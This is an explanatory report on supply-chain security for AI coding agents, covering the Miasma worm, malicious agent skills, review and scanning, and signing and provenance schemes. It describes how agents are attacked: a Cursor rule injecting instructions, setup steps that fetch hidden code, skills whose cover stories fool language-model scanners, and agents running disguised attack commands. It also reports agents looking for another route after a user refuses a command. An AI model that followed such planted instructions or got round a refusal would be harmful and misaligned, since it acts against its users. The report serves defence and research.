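Every malicious version carried a valid, accurate provenance attestation, because Red Hat's own build system had produced the packages after the intruder added steps to the build workflow. npm's trusted publishing checked which repository and workflow file a release came from, but not which branch (a parallel copy of the code), so it accepted the intruder's altered workflow on a temporary branch as Red Hat's. Verifying the attestation would have confirmed that a package came from Red Hat's pipeline without revealing that it contained malware.

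Red Hat removed the packages, revoked the stolen credentials and closed the incident on June 17. It found no product that contained a compromised version. The packages were meant for Red Hat's web console, which had no release during the attack. Red Hat's release process also strips installation scripts from packages before they reach the console.

On June 3, the worm spread through another 57 npm packages and also bypassed the registry by going directly into source repositories. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* documents this second route. Within 49 seconds, the attacker made the same change to five repositories belonging to one developer, including mantine-datatable, a library with 1,225 GitHub stars. The change looked like a routine dependency update but added no dependencies. It touched six files, five of which served only to start the malware in the sixth.

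SafeDep found matching files in more than 120 repositories, and the true number may be higher because GitHub's code search does not cover every branch. One of the repositories was an official Microsoft Azure project, where the attacker used a real contributor's stolen access token and dated the change to 2020. The campaign used configuration files for seven tools, according to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*.

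| Tool | What started the malware |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | A hook at the start of a session |
| Gemini CLI | A hook at the start of a session |
| Cursor | A standing rule that instructed the agent to run the file |
| VS Code | A task that runs when someone opens the folder |
| npm | The project's test command |
| Composer, for PHP | Installing the project's dependencies |
| Bundler, for Ruby | Installing the project's dependencies |

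Only the Cursor rule was a prompt injection, because it relied on a model following its instructions. The other six files contained commands that ordinary software would execute. Training a model to resist injections would not have stopped the hooks, which ran before the model could intervene, or the VS Code attack, which didn't need an agent. Most of the editors and agents showed a trust prompt first, but SafeDep says developers click through it without reading. Because the prompt appears only once, someone who had trusted mantine-datatable before June would probably have had no further warning.

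Checking packages would not have helped with this second route either, because the mantine-datatable developer's npm packages were clean and the malware was only in the source. SafeDep advises anyone with an affected copy to delete it without opening it, then clone the project again from a point before the attack. It also recommends treating unexpected changes to editor and agent settings as a sign of an attack, since most code reviews skip the folders that hold them.

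### A clean repository that leads to harmful code

Miasma's files were in the repository, so careful inspection would have exposed them. Mozilla's AI bug-bounty programme, 0DIN, demonstrated an attack that inspection would miss. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) had Claude Code set up a newly cloned project. Every file in the project would pass review, because the harmful code came from outside the repository during setup. That code gave the attacker control of the machine with all of the developer's permissions.

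Neither the developer nor the agent saw the code that ran. A digest of every file in the repository would have matched, because none of the files had changed. The attacker could also replace the outside code at any time without making a change in the repository that someone could review. Hall and Engelbrecht showed that this can happen, but not how often it would succeed against different agents. They recommend that agents show the user everything a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and whatever those scripts download. That is difficult to do completely, because a program may not decide what to download until it is running.

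### Opening the project somewhere disposable

If nobody can be sure what a project will run, the remaining option is to limit what it can steal or damage. Datadog Security Labs advises developers to treat trusting a project as equivalent to running its setup script, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials. The advice applies even to projects that look clean after a quick manual review.

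The harness itself has to run inside that environment, because isolating only its shell commands would leave the project's hooks and MCP servers outside it. NVIDIA's testers recommend a full virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, because simpler sandboxes share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there could let the code escape. They also recommend destroying the environment after each task, or at least rebuilding it regularly, so that old credentials and private code don't accumulate.

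NVIDIA's testers consider the extra computing power a virtual machine needs modest next to what the model uses. The inconvenience to developers is probably a bigger drawback. They have to set up their tools again in each new environment, and an agent without credentials cannot download private packages, test against a company's cloud services or publish its work. NVIDIA's testers suggest supplying only the credentials a task requires, preferably ones that expire quickly, but any code in the project may be able to use them until they expire. If the agent fixes a bug and the developer copies the whole folder back to their usual machine, the project's configuration files are copied too, and they can run the next time the developer opens the folder.

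## Can review catch harmful code before it runs?

Review catches a good deal of harmful code, but every kind of reviewer misses some. A person approving a command usually sees only the command. A rule-based scanner flags only code that matches the patterns its developers wrote. A language model can read code and prose together and judge whether they fit the stated purpose, but a plausible explanation in the text can mislead it into passing harmful code. All three also raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber the correct ones because most software is harmless.

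### People approving commands

Users pay less attention to permission prompts when they see them constantly, even though they know what they asked for and should be good judges of whether an agent's next command serves the task. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites Anthropic data in which users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

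Most of the commands an agent proposes are safe, so even a careful user would approve most of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test Anthropic ran with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The model that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well late in a session.

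Anthropic makes the product that did best in this comparison and used the result to justify a new default. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless commands were blocked, and a model can block more dangerous commands simply by blocking more commands overall. Still, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from approval fatigue.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something worth reading. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans an agent proposes, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections must be about design rather than danger, but they still suggest that users read the plans.

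A permission prompt often gives the user little information for judging a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 cases, some of them among the 80, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the user's files. If the command runs a setup script, for instance, the user authorizes everything in the script without seeing any of it.

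*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. It also notes that when a user refuses a command, agents look for another way to finish the task, so a user who was right to refuse may soon have to judge another command with the same effect.

Developers who review code carefully don't always take the same care with approval prompts. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70% of respondents who knew of an incident or a worrying practice often approved without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't. Heavy users probably hear about more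 incidents and face more prompts, which may explain the difference. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more unexamined approvals than other developers for six of seven types of action.

Prompts also take time. Anthropic says that among its business customers, users of auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although the teams that adopt it may already have been more productive.

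### People reading code, and the xz backdoor

Someone who reads a code change before accepting it has more time and context than someone answering a prompt. The reviewer can still miss harmful code that is somewhere they don't look, as happened in 2024 with xz Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include.

One volunteer had maintained xz for years. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful changes and eventually earned enough trust to become a co-maintainer who could publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a hidden backdoor. The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on affected machines through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer.

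Jia Tan put the backdoor's harmful program in the public repository, disguised as test data, which reviewers have little reason to read as code. The instructions that built it into the finished library were only in the release archive, the packaged source that Linux distributions download. Release archives of projects like xz normally include some generated files that the repository lacks, so one more difference did not stand out. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) calls this mismatch between package and source a classic of supply-chain attacks.

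The attacker, Jia Tan, was an authorized maintainer and also signed both releases. The signatures were valid and correctly showed that an authorized maintainer had published those exact files.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the xz backdoor while investigating slow SSH logins, not through code review. The logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to xz and published his findings on March 29, 2024. The affected versions had already reached development editions of Debian and Fedora, but not their stable releases, and the distributions went back to earlier versions.

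A reviewer could have found the discrepancy by comparing the release archive with the repository. Provenance tying the archive to an automated build from the repository would have served the same purpose. Neither check would have ruled out the attack, because a trusted maintainer could have put the build instructions in the repository too and hoped that nobody understood them.

### Rule-based scanners

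A rule-based scanner can check thousands of files cheaply and consistently. It may look for fingerprints of known malware, calls to dangerous functions, or passwords left in the code. It works best on attacks that resemble earlier ones. It cannot determine a program's purpose, so it may treat a backup tool and data-stealing malware alike if both read files and send them elsewhere.

In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) tested the behavioural-analysis part of an open-source Cisco scanner on 906 skills. This part detected 35% of the malicious skills and raised false alarms on 18.1% of the harmless ones.

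Scanners can't detect harmful instructions in content they don't inspect. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) tested five public skill scanners on 36 skills whose harmful instructions were in images, and no scanner flagged more than 11.1% of the skills. Even that figure overstates the scanners' performance, because most of the alerts concerned features that were also in the clean versions of the same skills.

Rewriting the code can also defeat a scanner. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes tests with harmful skills whose code had been rewritten to look different but do the same thing. Some scanners no longer detected them. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that combines rules with a language model, detected every one, but it also flagged between 80% and 93% of harmless skills, so its warnings give a user almost no help in deciding what to install.

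Scanners often disagree about which code to flag. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on the 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub on May 31, 2026. ClawHub is the main skill marketplace for OpenClaw, a personal AI agent that people run on their own machines. The scanners were SkillSpector; a set of rules for code and text; and VirusTotal, which combines about seventy antivirus engines. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but all three flagged only 468 of them. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by just one scanner.

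The scanners disagree mainly because they look for different things. VirusTotal searches the bundled files for malware, while SkillSpector checks whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's review judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. SkillSpector had no result for the other 192, so its low count is weak evidence of how well it detects malware.

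ClawHub used information such as where a skill came from to judge 50 of the 206 to be malicious, although no scanner had flagged them. But that final review is also automated, and a language model makes nearly all of its decisions. Koc and colleagues therefore warn that their data measures how often scanners agree, not how often they are right.

### Language models as reviewers

A model can detect problems that no fixed rule covers, such as a calendar skill with instructions to hide its activity from the user. A model costs more to run than a set of rules, which tempts operators to use weaker models and give them only part of each file. It is also vulnerable to prompt injection from the text it reviews.

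In June 2026, Trail of Bits, a security company, reported that it had written four malicious skills and got them past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and the marketplace skills.sh, which uses three scanners from outside companies. Most of these systems combine rules with a model. Between them, the four skills relied on these weaknesses:

- A scanner read only part of a very long file.
- A scanner did not unpack a document that contained the real instructions.
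- A scanner read the harmless source code but not the compiled version that would run, a mismatch similar to the one in xz.
- A model accepted a cover story that presented a harmful change as ordinary company policy.

Three of the skills took less than an hour in total to devise and build. The cover story took a few hours because the testers had to adjust the wording until it worked. This was easy because they, like any attacker, could use the scanner and get consistent feedback from it. When Cisco's scanner used Claude Sonnet 4.6, it raised three low-severity concerns about the skill with the cover story but still rated it safe.

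A more capable model would probably have recognized the cover story as false, but would not have helped with the first three weaknesses, because the model never received the harmful part. ClawHub's reviewer used GPT-5.5 by default and missed the skill with the very long file. Trail of Bits contributed a stricter mode to Cisco's scanner that rejects file types it cannot inspect. That would stop the skill with compiled code but not the one with the cover story.

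Making a model ignore the explanations that come with code would be a mistake, because the model would then reject useful software. Trail of Bits found that a script in Anthropic's official skills for Office documents loads its own code into another program, which would normally look very suspicious. The stated reason is that this gets around a restriction in some sandboxes, which is most likely true. Cisco's model rated the risk as low based on that explanation, while one of the scanner's fixed rules rated it as medium. A model that believes such explanations can still be fooled by a false one.

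A company called AIR ran a larger demonstration later that month. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR published a fake skill on a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. By AIR's account, the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Every scanner AIR tried marked it as safe, and it had GitHub stars, which people often take as a sign of quality.

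AIR deliberately made the skill harmless. It only collected the user's email address, so the scanners' "safe" verdict was defensible at the time. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* explains that the danger came from an outside web page the skill sent agents to, which its owner could rewrite after the scan. The test shows how far an unvetted skill can spread, but it is weaker evidence about how well scanners recognize malware.

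### The agent as its own last reviewer

If a malicious skill gets past every scanner, the agent that loads it may still refuse to follow it. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 471 attack commands from a public library for security testers and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description for every command. This produced 2,826 skill files, each presenting its command as a routine setup step. The researchers then asked two coding agents to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of the files, with every action approved automatically.

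| Agent and model | Runs in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% to 96.1% |
| Qwen Code with Qwen3-Coder-Plus | 71.6% to 74.0% |

The agents explicitly recognized a danger in only 1.99% of the 5,629 completed runs. Most of the other failed attacks failed because the agent overlooked the setup step, or mentioned it without committing to run it. In 10.1% of the failed attacks on Qwen Code, the agent declined a step because it was unrelated to the task. Declining unrelated steps is a useful defence even when the agent doesn't realize the command is harmful.

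The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent announced that it would run the command, so the figures may overstate how often a command caused harm. They also come from a single task and only two agents, neither of which used the strongest model available. Nobody had asked the agents to check the skills for malware, so the experiment is a poor guide to how a dedicated AI reviewer would perform. But it suggests that users should not rely on an agent to catch malware while it is doing other work.

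### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

A reviewer can compare a skill's description with its behaviour instead of asking a model for a general opinion. Wu and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks call this behavioural integrity verification. Their system uses a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, using the network or handling credentials, and works in four steps.

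1. Ordinary software and a language model read the skill's description and list the capabilities it declares, D.
2. Ordinary software analyses the code, and a model reads the instructions, to list the capabilities the skill actually has, A.
3. The system compares the two lists. The difference A \ D contains undisclosed capabilities, and D \ A contains declared capabilities that the skill never uses.
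4. A model judges the skill with this evidence in front of it. A fixed rule can overrule a verdict of "safe" if the evidence shows a serious threat, such as code that downloads a program and then runs it.

Suppose a weather skill declares that it uses the network, but its code also reads stored passwords. Reading passwords would be in A \ D, and the system would look for a path by which the passwords could leave the machine.

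A mismatch alone is weak evidence that a skill is harmful. The researchers found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of the 49,943 skills they collected from OpenClaw's registry in early 2026. They attributed 81.1% of the mismatches they classified to developer oversights, such as permissions copied from a template.

They compared the system with Cisco's rules and with a model that read each skill once without the extra evidence. That model and the system's judge were both Claude Opus 4.6. Of the 906 skills, 404 were malicious and 502 were harmless.

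| Reviewer | Detected, all malicious skills | Detected, real malware only | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based scanner | 35% | 39% | 18.1% |
| Model alone | 69% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Behavioural integrity verification | 93% | 64% | 2.2% |

The figures for real malware are the better guide for a marketplace. Only 44 of the malicious skills came from actual attacks, and the researchers generated the other 360 with methods from two earlier benchmarks. With so few real samples, the true figure behind the 64% could easily be anywhere from about 49% to 76%. The advantage over the model alone is still considerable, and since both used the same model, it must come from the added evidence and the fixed rule. In one real case, the judge called a skill safe although it contained a hidden backdoor, and the rule corrected the verdict.

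The system never runs the skill, so it can miss behaviour that appears only during execution. It also records that data leaves the machine but not where the data goes, so it can't distinguish a skill that contacts its own company's server from one that contacts an attacker's.

*SkillSentry* uses more resources because it runs each skill in an artificial environment built to provoke the suspected behaviour, then compares the same task with and without the skill. If the harm occurs only with the skill, rewriting the code cannot disguise it. Koc and colleagues consider this kind of testing the most accurate available, but difficult to apply to a whole marketplace because of the resources it requires.

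### How many skills are malicious?

How accurate a reviewer needs to be depends partly on how much malware there is. Published audits report very different amounts because they count different things.

The security company Koi (2026) checked every skill on the ClawHub marketplace in early February 2026 and found 341 malicious ones. A person confirmed each finding. One campaign accounted for 335 of them. Koi updated its count on February 16, after the marketplace had nearly quadrupled.

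Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues scanned ClawHub that same month, along with the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, for *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a study from the security company Snyk. They counted each combination of author and skill ID once, however many versions it had, and also confirmed the malicious cases by hand.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces in December 2025 and scanned them automatically for vulnerabilities.

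| Audit | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | Over 10,700 | 824 malicious (about 8%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 malicious (1.9%) |
| Wu and colleagues, early 2026 | 49,943 | 4,397 malicious, as predicted by a classifier (8.8%) |
| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 | 206 malicious (0.3%) and 25,504 suspicious (37.8%), as judged by ClawHub's automated review |
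| Liu and colleagues, December 2025 | 31,132 | 26.1% with at least one vulnerability |

The 26.1% applies to the 31,132 skills that remained after Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, deleted projects and other unsuitable entries, not to all 42,447, as Li and colleagues report. Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" broadly, to include code meant to do harm, careless code that an outsider could exploit, and practices that are merely risky, such as requesting access to more files than necessary. Their scanner cannot reliably tell these apart. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, at 67.4%, partly because testing tools legitimately do what attackers do. Only 5.2% of the skills had the high-severity patterns that the researchers regard as strong signs of malicious intent.

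Adding the vulnerable skills to the malicious ones would therefore give a meaningless total. Many malicious skills would be counted twice, since malicious code is one of the things that makes a skill "vulnerable". In Snyk's study, for example, the 76 malicious skills were among the 534 with at least one critical issue. The total would also hide the fact that the two kinds of skill need different responses. An honest author needs to fix a careless skill, while a marketplace should remove a malicious one and ban its publisher.

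Even the share of skills found to be malicious differs almost thirtyfold between Wu and colleagues and Koc and colleagues, who examined the same marketplace within a few months of each other. The gap is probably due less to ClawHub's removal of many malicious skills in early 2026 than to different thresholds for calling a skill malicious. ClawHub's review labeled more than a third of all skills "suspicious", and a stricter classifier might call many of those malicious.

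### Why most alarms can be false

How likely a flagged skill is to be malicious depends heavily on the share of all skills that are malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, and a scanner detects 95% of the malicious skills but also flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 198 | 293 |
| No alarm | 5 | 9,702 | 9,707 |
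| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, about a third, are real, because the 2% false-alarm rate applies to 99 times as many skills as the 95% detection rate. In general, if p is the share of skills that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

On ClawHub in early February 2026, when around one skill in ten was malicious, 84% of the same scanner's alarms would have been real. If only 0.3% of skills were malicious, the share that ClawHub's own review found in May, about one alarm in eight would be real. As a marketplace gets cleaner, a larger share of a scanner's alarms are false, even if the scanner is as good as before.

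Few real scanners are as accurate as the one in the example. Wu and colleagues found that their own system detected 64% of real malware. At the rates they measured, it would catch 64 attacks among the 10,000 skills, miss 36 and raise 218 false alarms. Cisco's rules would catch 39 attacks and raise about 1,790 false alarms.

A person who spent 15 minutes on each of the 293 alarms in the example would need about 73 hours. People who see mostly false alarms also tend to stop taking them seriously. Koc and colleagues cite studies in which software engineers routinely ignored or suppressed scanner warnings.

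Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces block any skill with a critical finding until a person has checked it. In their data, this would have blocked 534 of 3,984 skills, including all 76 confirmed malicious ones, about one in seven of those blocked. This doesn't show that the rule would catch all malware, because the researchers found the 76 by checking skills that their scanners had flagged, and the count excludes any malicious skills the scanners missed.

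### What review has achieved

ClawHub's screening is imperfect but useful. After the campaigns of early 2026, ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal and its own reviewer, ClawScan, and blocking downloads of any skill they flagged as malicious. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, ClawHub has since removed the skills from those campaigns or marked them as malicious. Attackers who publish hundreds of near-identical skills are easy to stop this way, because one confirmed example helps identify the rest.

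Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 found five malicious skills on ClawHub that screening had not blocked. Two closely copied the method of the earlier campaign but used a new server and new malware, and one of them had received a passing verdict. A third was so large that scanners skipped its contents, and it was still available in mid-May although another company had exposed it in March. The last two needed no conventional malware. They manipulated agents to make money for their publishers, one by steering users towards products that earned a commission and the other by pooling users' cryptocurrency. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts.

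Selecting a small collection of skills seems to work better than screening a large one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found no critical issues in the 100 most-used skills on skills.sh, but they did not scan the rest of that marketplace. Attackers can inflate download counts, so popularity is not a safe substitute for review. Trail of Bits advises organizations to choose the skills their staff and agents may use and to control who can add or update them.

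A marketplace can also make review easier by limiting what it accepts. ClawHub allows only certain file types in a skill and excludes compiled programs and archives. Trail of Bits observes that this rules out many attacks without meaningfully restricting what skills can do. The restriction would not have prevented the oversized file or the cover story. It does let a reviewer read everything in the package, though the publisher may change the package later.

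## How does signing work, and what does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature proves that whoever held a particular private key signed an exact sequence of bytes. If a reviewer signs the file they approved, users can confirm that they have received the same file. The signature does not show whether the key belonged to the right person, whether a newer version exists or whether the code is harmless.

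### From a file to a signature

Signing and checking a file takes three steps.

1. The publisher computes the file's digest, H(file). H is a public hash function such as SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. There is no known practical way to construct two files with the same digest.
2. The publisher's software combines the digest with a private key, which is a long secret number, to produce the signature, sig.
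3. A user computes the digest of the copy they received and runs Verify(pk, H(file), sig). Here pk is the publisher's public key, which is mathematically linked to the private key but safe to publish. The check returns true only if the matching private key produced sig for exactly that digest.

Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public key. A digest alone offers less protection, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually also replace the digest shown beside the download link. The attacker would also need the private key to replace a signed file without detection.

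The result of Verify does not depend on what the file does. Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026), in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, built MCP tools with hidden routines that leak a user's documents, then signed them in the normal way. The signature covers the hidden routines along with the rest of the code, so the check returns true. A valid signature also doesn't show that a file is current, so an old version with a known security flaw still passes the check after a fixed version is released.

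### Whose key is it?

If a user checks an attacker's file with the attacker's public key, Verify returns true. The user therefore needs a reliable way to learn the publisher's public key. According to the *Overview* from Sigstore, an open-source project that provides free signing tools, the publisher must also keep the private key from being lost or stolen and, if that fails, convince users that the replacement key is genuine.

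*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes how two Linux distributions faced these difficulties in 2008. An intruder broke into the server where Fedora's staff signed software, and might have captured the passphrase that protected the key. Fedora sent users a new key in a package signed with the old one, which the intruder might have had. At Red Hat, an intruder got several malicious versions of the login program OpenSSH signed. Red Hat believes that special hardware kept the intruder from copying the key, but it had no secure way to make users' machines reject the signed packages. Samuel and colleagues treat being able to get any file signed as equivalent to stealing the key, because users' machines can't distinguish the two cases.

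#### Certificates

A certificate is a statement, signed by an organization called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named party. The user's machine comes with the keys of a few authorities and can use them to check the keys of thousands of publishers.

The weakness is that the machine has to trust every authority on its list. VeriSign once issued a certificate in Microsoft's name to an attacker who claimed to work there. Samuel and colleagues also point out that a government can compel an authority to issue a false certificate, which may be hard to revoke. They consider certificates riskier than giving users the publisher's key directly, because there are more keys to steal. But direct distribution is difficult when software comes from thousands of strangers, as it does for coding agents.

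#### The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) on the assumption that somebody will eventually steal a key. TUF divides signing among several roles, each with its own keys, so that one stolen key does limited damage. TUF's *Roles and metadata* describes four required roles.

| Role | What it signs | What this helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for every role, and how many of them must sign | One stolen key giving a thief control of everything |
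| Targets | The digests and sizes of the files that users install | Substitution of a malicious file |
| Snapshot | The current versions of the targets lists | Mixing files from different dates |
| Timestamp | The digest of the current snapshot | Hiding an update from users |

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it signs new statements often, while the other keys can stay offline. The timestamp key is therefore the easiest to steal, but a thief who has only that key cannot add a malicious file, because the file also needs the targets role's signature.

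A role can also require several signatures. Suppose the root role requires signatures from three of five keys, and a thief has a 1% chance of obtaining each key. If the thefts are independent, the chance of obtaining at least three is about 10 × 0.01³, or one in 100,000, compared with one in 100 for a single key. Most of that advantage disappears if all five keys are on the same server.

Every statement in TUF has an expiry date, and a user's software can refuse a list that has expired or is older than the last one it saw. These checks address two attacks that TUF's *Security* page calls freezing, where an attacker keeps showing the user the same old files, and rollback, where the attacker presents files older than those the user already has. Software can detect that something is wrong during a freeze, but it cannot get the update if the attacker controls the connection.

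#### Short-lived certificates and a public log

Sigstore removes the long-lived private key. A signer proves control of an account instead, as follows.

1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys in memory.
2. An identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, issues a token that confirms who the signer is. For an automated build, the token names the repository and the workflow, which is the file of instructions for the build.
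3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the token and issues a certificate that links this identity to the new public key. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio* page, the certificate lasts 10 minutes.
4. The software signs the file and discards the private key. It records the file's digest, the signature and the certificate in a public log called Rekor, which accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to alter old ones.

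A user's software later checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects. The log entry includes a signed timestamp, so the user can confirm, even a year later, that the signing took place within the 10 minutes.

There is no signing key to steal afterwards, but an attacker who takes over the account can get a genuine certificate. Sigstore's *Security model* relies on detecting such certificates rather than preventing them, since each one has to appear in a public log before users' software will trust it. Fulcio does not monitor that log, so the account's owner has to notice the entry. The owner may notice too late to protect an agent that installed the package a minute after its release.

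Sigstore builds on the other two approaches. Its Fulcio service is a certificate authority, and the project protects its own root keys using TUF's principles, dividing responsibility among five keyholders from different companies and universities.

### Publishing without a password

Trusted publishing uses the same kind of identity token for uploads. A maintainer first tells the registry which repository and workflow may release a package. When the workflow runs, the build platform gives it a short-lived token that names both, and the registry accepts the upload only if they match those the maintainer registered.

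This removes a common target for thieves, because no publishing password is stored on a laptop or in a project's settings. But code running inside the workflow can use the token while it is valid. Attackers did this in May 2026 to publish malicious versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries.

The registry checks this when it receives the package. Users who want to check the package's origin themselves need a record of how it was built.

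### A signed record of the build

A provenance attestation is such a record, and most follow the format of in-toto, an open framework for securing the steps of software production. An in-toto statement has three main parts. The subject identifies the file by its digest, the predicate type gives the kind of claim, and the predicate contains the claim itself. A provenance predicate identifies the build platform and the build's inputs, including the source repository. For example, the statement might record that a file with digest h came from the release workflow of a particular repository on GitHub's build service.

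The same format can carry other claims, such as the results of a security scan. in-toto doesn't prescribe what a claim contains, while SLSA specifies what provenance must contain and how far a user can rely on it. Each SLSA build level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | Provenance exists | Catches honest mistakes, but is trivial to forge |
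| 2 | A hosted platform runs the build and signs the provenance | Detects changes made after the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Resists tampering during the build |

npm's built-in provenance meets Level 2, which stops some attacks. An impostor who registers a similar package cannot produce provenance from the real project's repository. But at Level 2, the build steps may be able to reach the signing credentials, and one build may be able to affect another, for example through a cache of earlier build results. If an attacker puts malicious code in the cache, the next release may include it, and the provenance will still name the correct repository and workflow.

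Level 3 requires the platform to prevent this. Builds that run at the same time must not influence each other, and each build must run in a fresh environment that earlier builds cannot affect. Using a cache must not change the output. Steps that the project's developers define must not be able to access the signing key.

Under SLSA, a Level 2 build requires users to trust each developer who can influence it, while a Level 3 build requires them to trust the platform. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users also have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

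Even Level 3 only ensures that the platform carried out the build faithfully, and it doesn't protect against a malicious insider at the platform. A package's level also doesn't apply to its dependencies, which may have no provenance. SLSA deliberately leaves dependencies out because otherwise no project could reach a level until all its dependencies had. SLSA now has a draft Dependency Track, which would record what an organization checked before it admitted each outside package.

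### Joining review to signing

Build provenance can identify the commit (a saved version of the source with its own digest) that a file came from, but it does not show whether anyone reviewed that commit. SLSA (2025) addressed this by adding a Source Track in version 1.2, released that November.

SLSA's *Source* requirements define four levels. Level 1 requires a version control system. At Level 2, the system that hosts the source also preserves the full history and produces tamper-resistant evidence of who made each change, when, and under which controls. At Level 3, the hosting system enforces the project's own rules, such as requiring tests to pass. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change on a protected branch.

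A user can then combine the two kinds of evidence:

- The source attestation shows that commit c went through two-party review.
- The build provenance shows that a trusted platform built a file with digest h from commit c.
- The user's own computation shows that H(file) = h.

If all three hold, the user has software built from reviewed source. The commit's digest appears in both attestations, so an attacker cannot attach an honest review to a build of a different commit.

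The rules require the approval to cover the final version, so an author cannot add code after the reviewer has agreed. The approval also applies only to a particular repository and branch. A policy that required this evidence would probably have rejected the Red Hat packages in the Miasma attack, because the intruder built them from a temporary branch.

The track also defines a trusted person as a human. If a coding agent submits a change under its own account, two people must review it, and a second AI model cannot replace either of them. A project may exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. An agent that a stranger can redirect with a sentence in a bug report arguably violates the spirit of that condition, even if its code is secure.

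Two-party review would have made the xz backdoor harder to introduce, since Jia Tan would have needed another maintainer's approval. But SLSA allows pseudonymous contributors, so a patient attacker could earn trust under two names.

### One policy, four files

Suppose a developer lets an agent install version 2.4 of a note-taking tool under a verification policy with three conditions. The source must be the tool's official repository, the build must have used its release workflow, and the file's digest must match the one the developer's team recorded when it approved version 2.4. Four different files arrive under the tool's name.

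| File | Valid signature? | Expected source and workflow? | Approved digest? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned file | No | Unknown | Possibly | Reject |
| File signed by the wrong identity | Yes | No | No | Reject |
| File altered after signing | No | Named in the original record, which no longer applies | No | Reject |
| Harmful code from the right identity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |

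The policy rejects the unsigned file even if its bytes are correct, because there is no evidence of its source. The altered file still has the original signature, but its digest has changed, so the signature no longer matches.

The policy accepts the last file because the harmful code was already in version 2.4 when the team approved it. Perhaps a dishonest publisher or an intruder added the code to the source, and the team's reviewer missed it. If the harmful code had first appeared in version 2.5, the recorded digest would have blocked it until somebody approved the update.

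A signature can be valid without meeting the verifier's policy, as the file signed by the wrong identity shows. Anyone with an ordinary email account can get a valid Sigstore signature for any file, including malware, and a program that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept the file. Similarly, a recorded digest offers no protection unless the installer compares it with the file.

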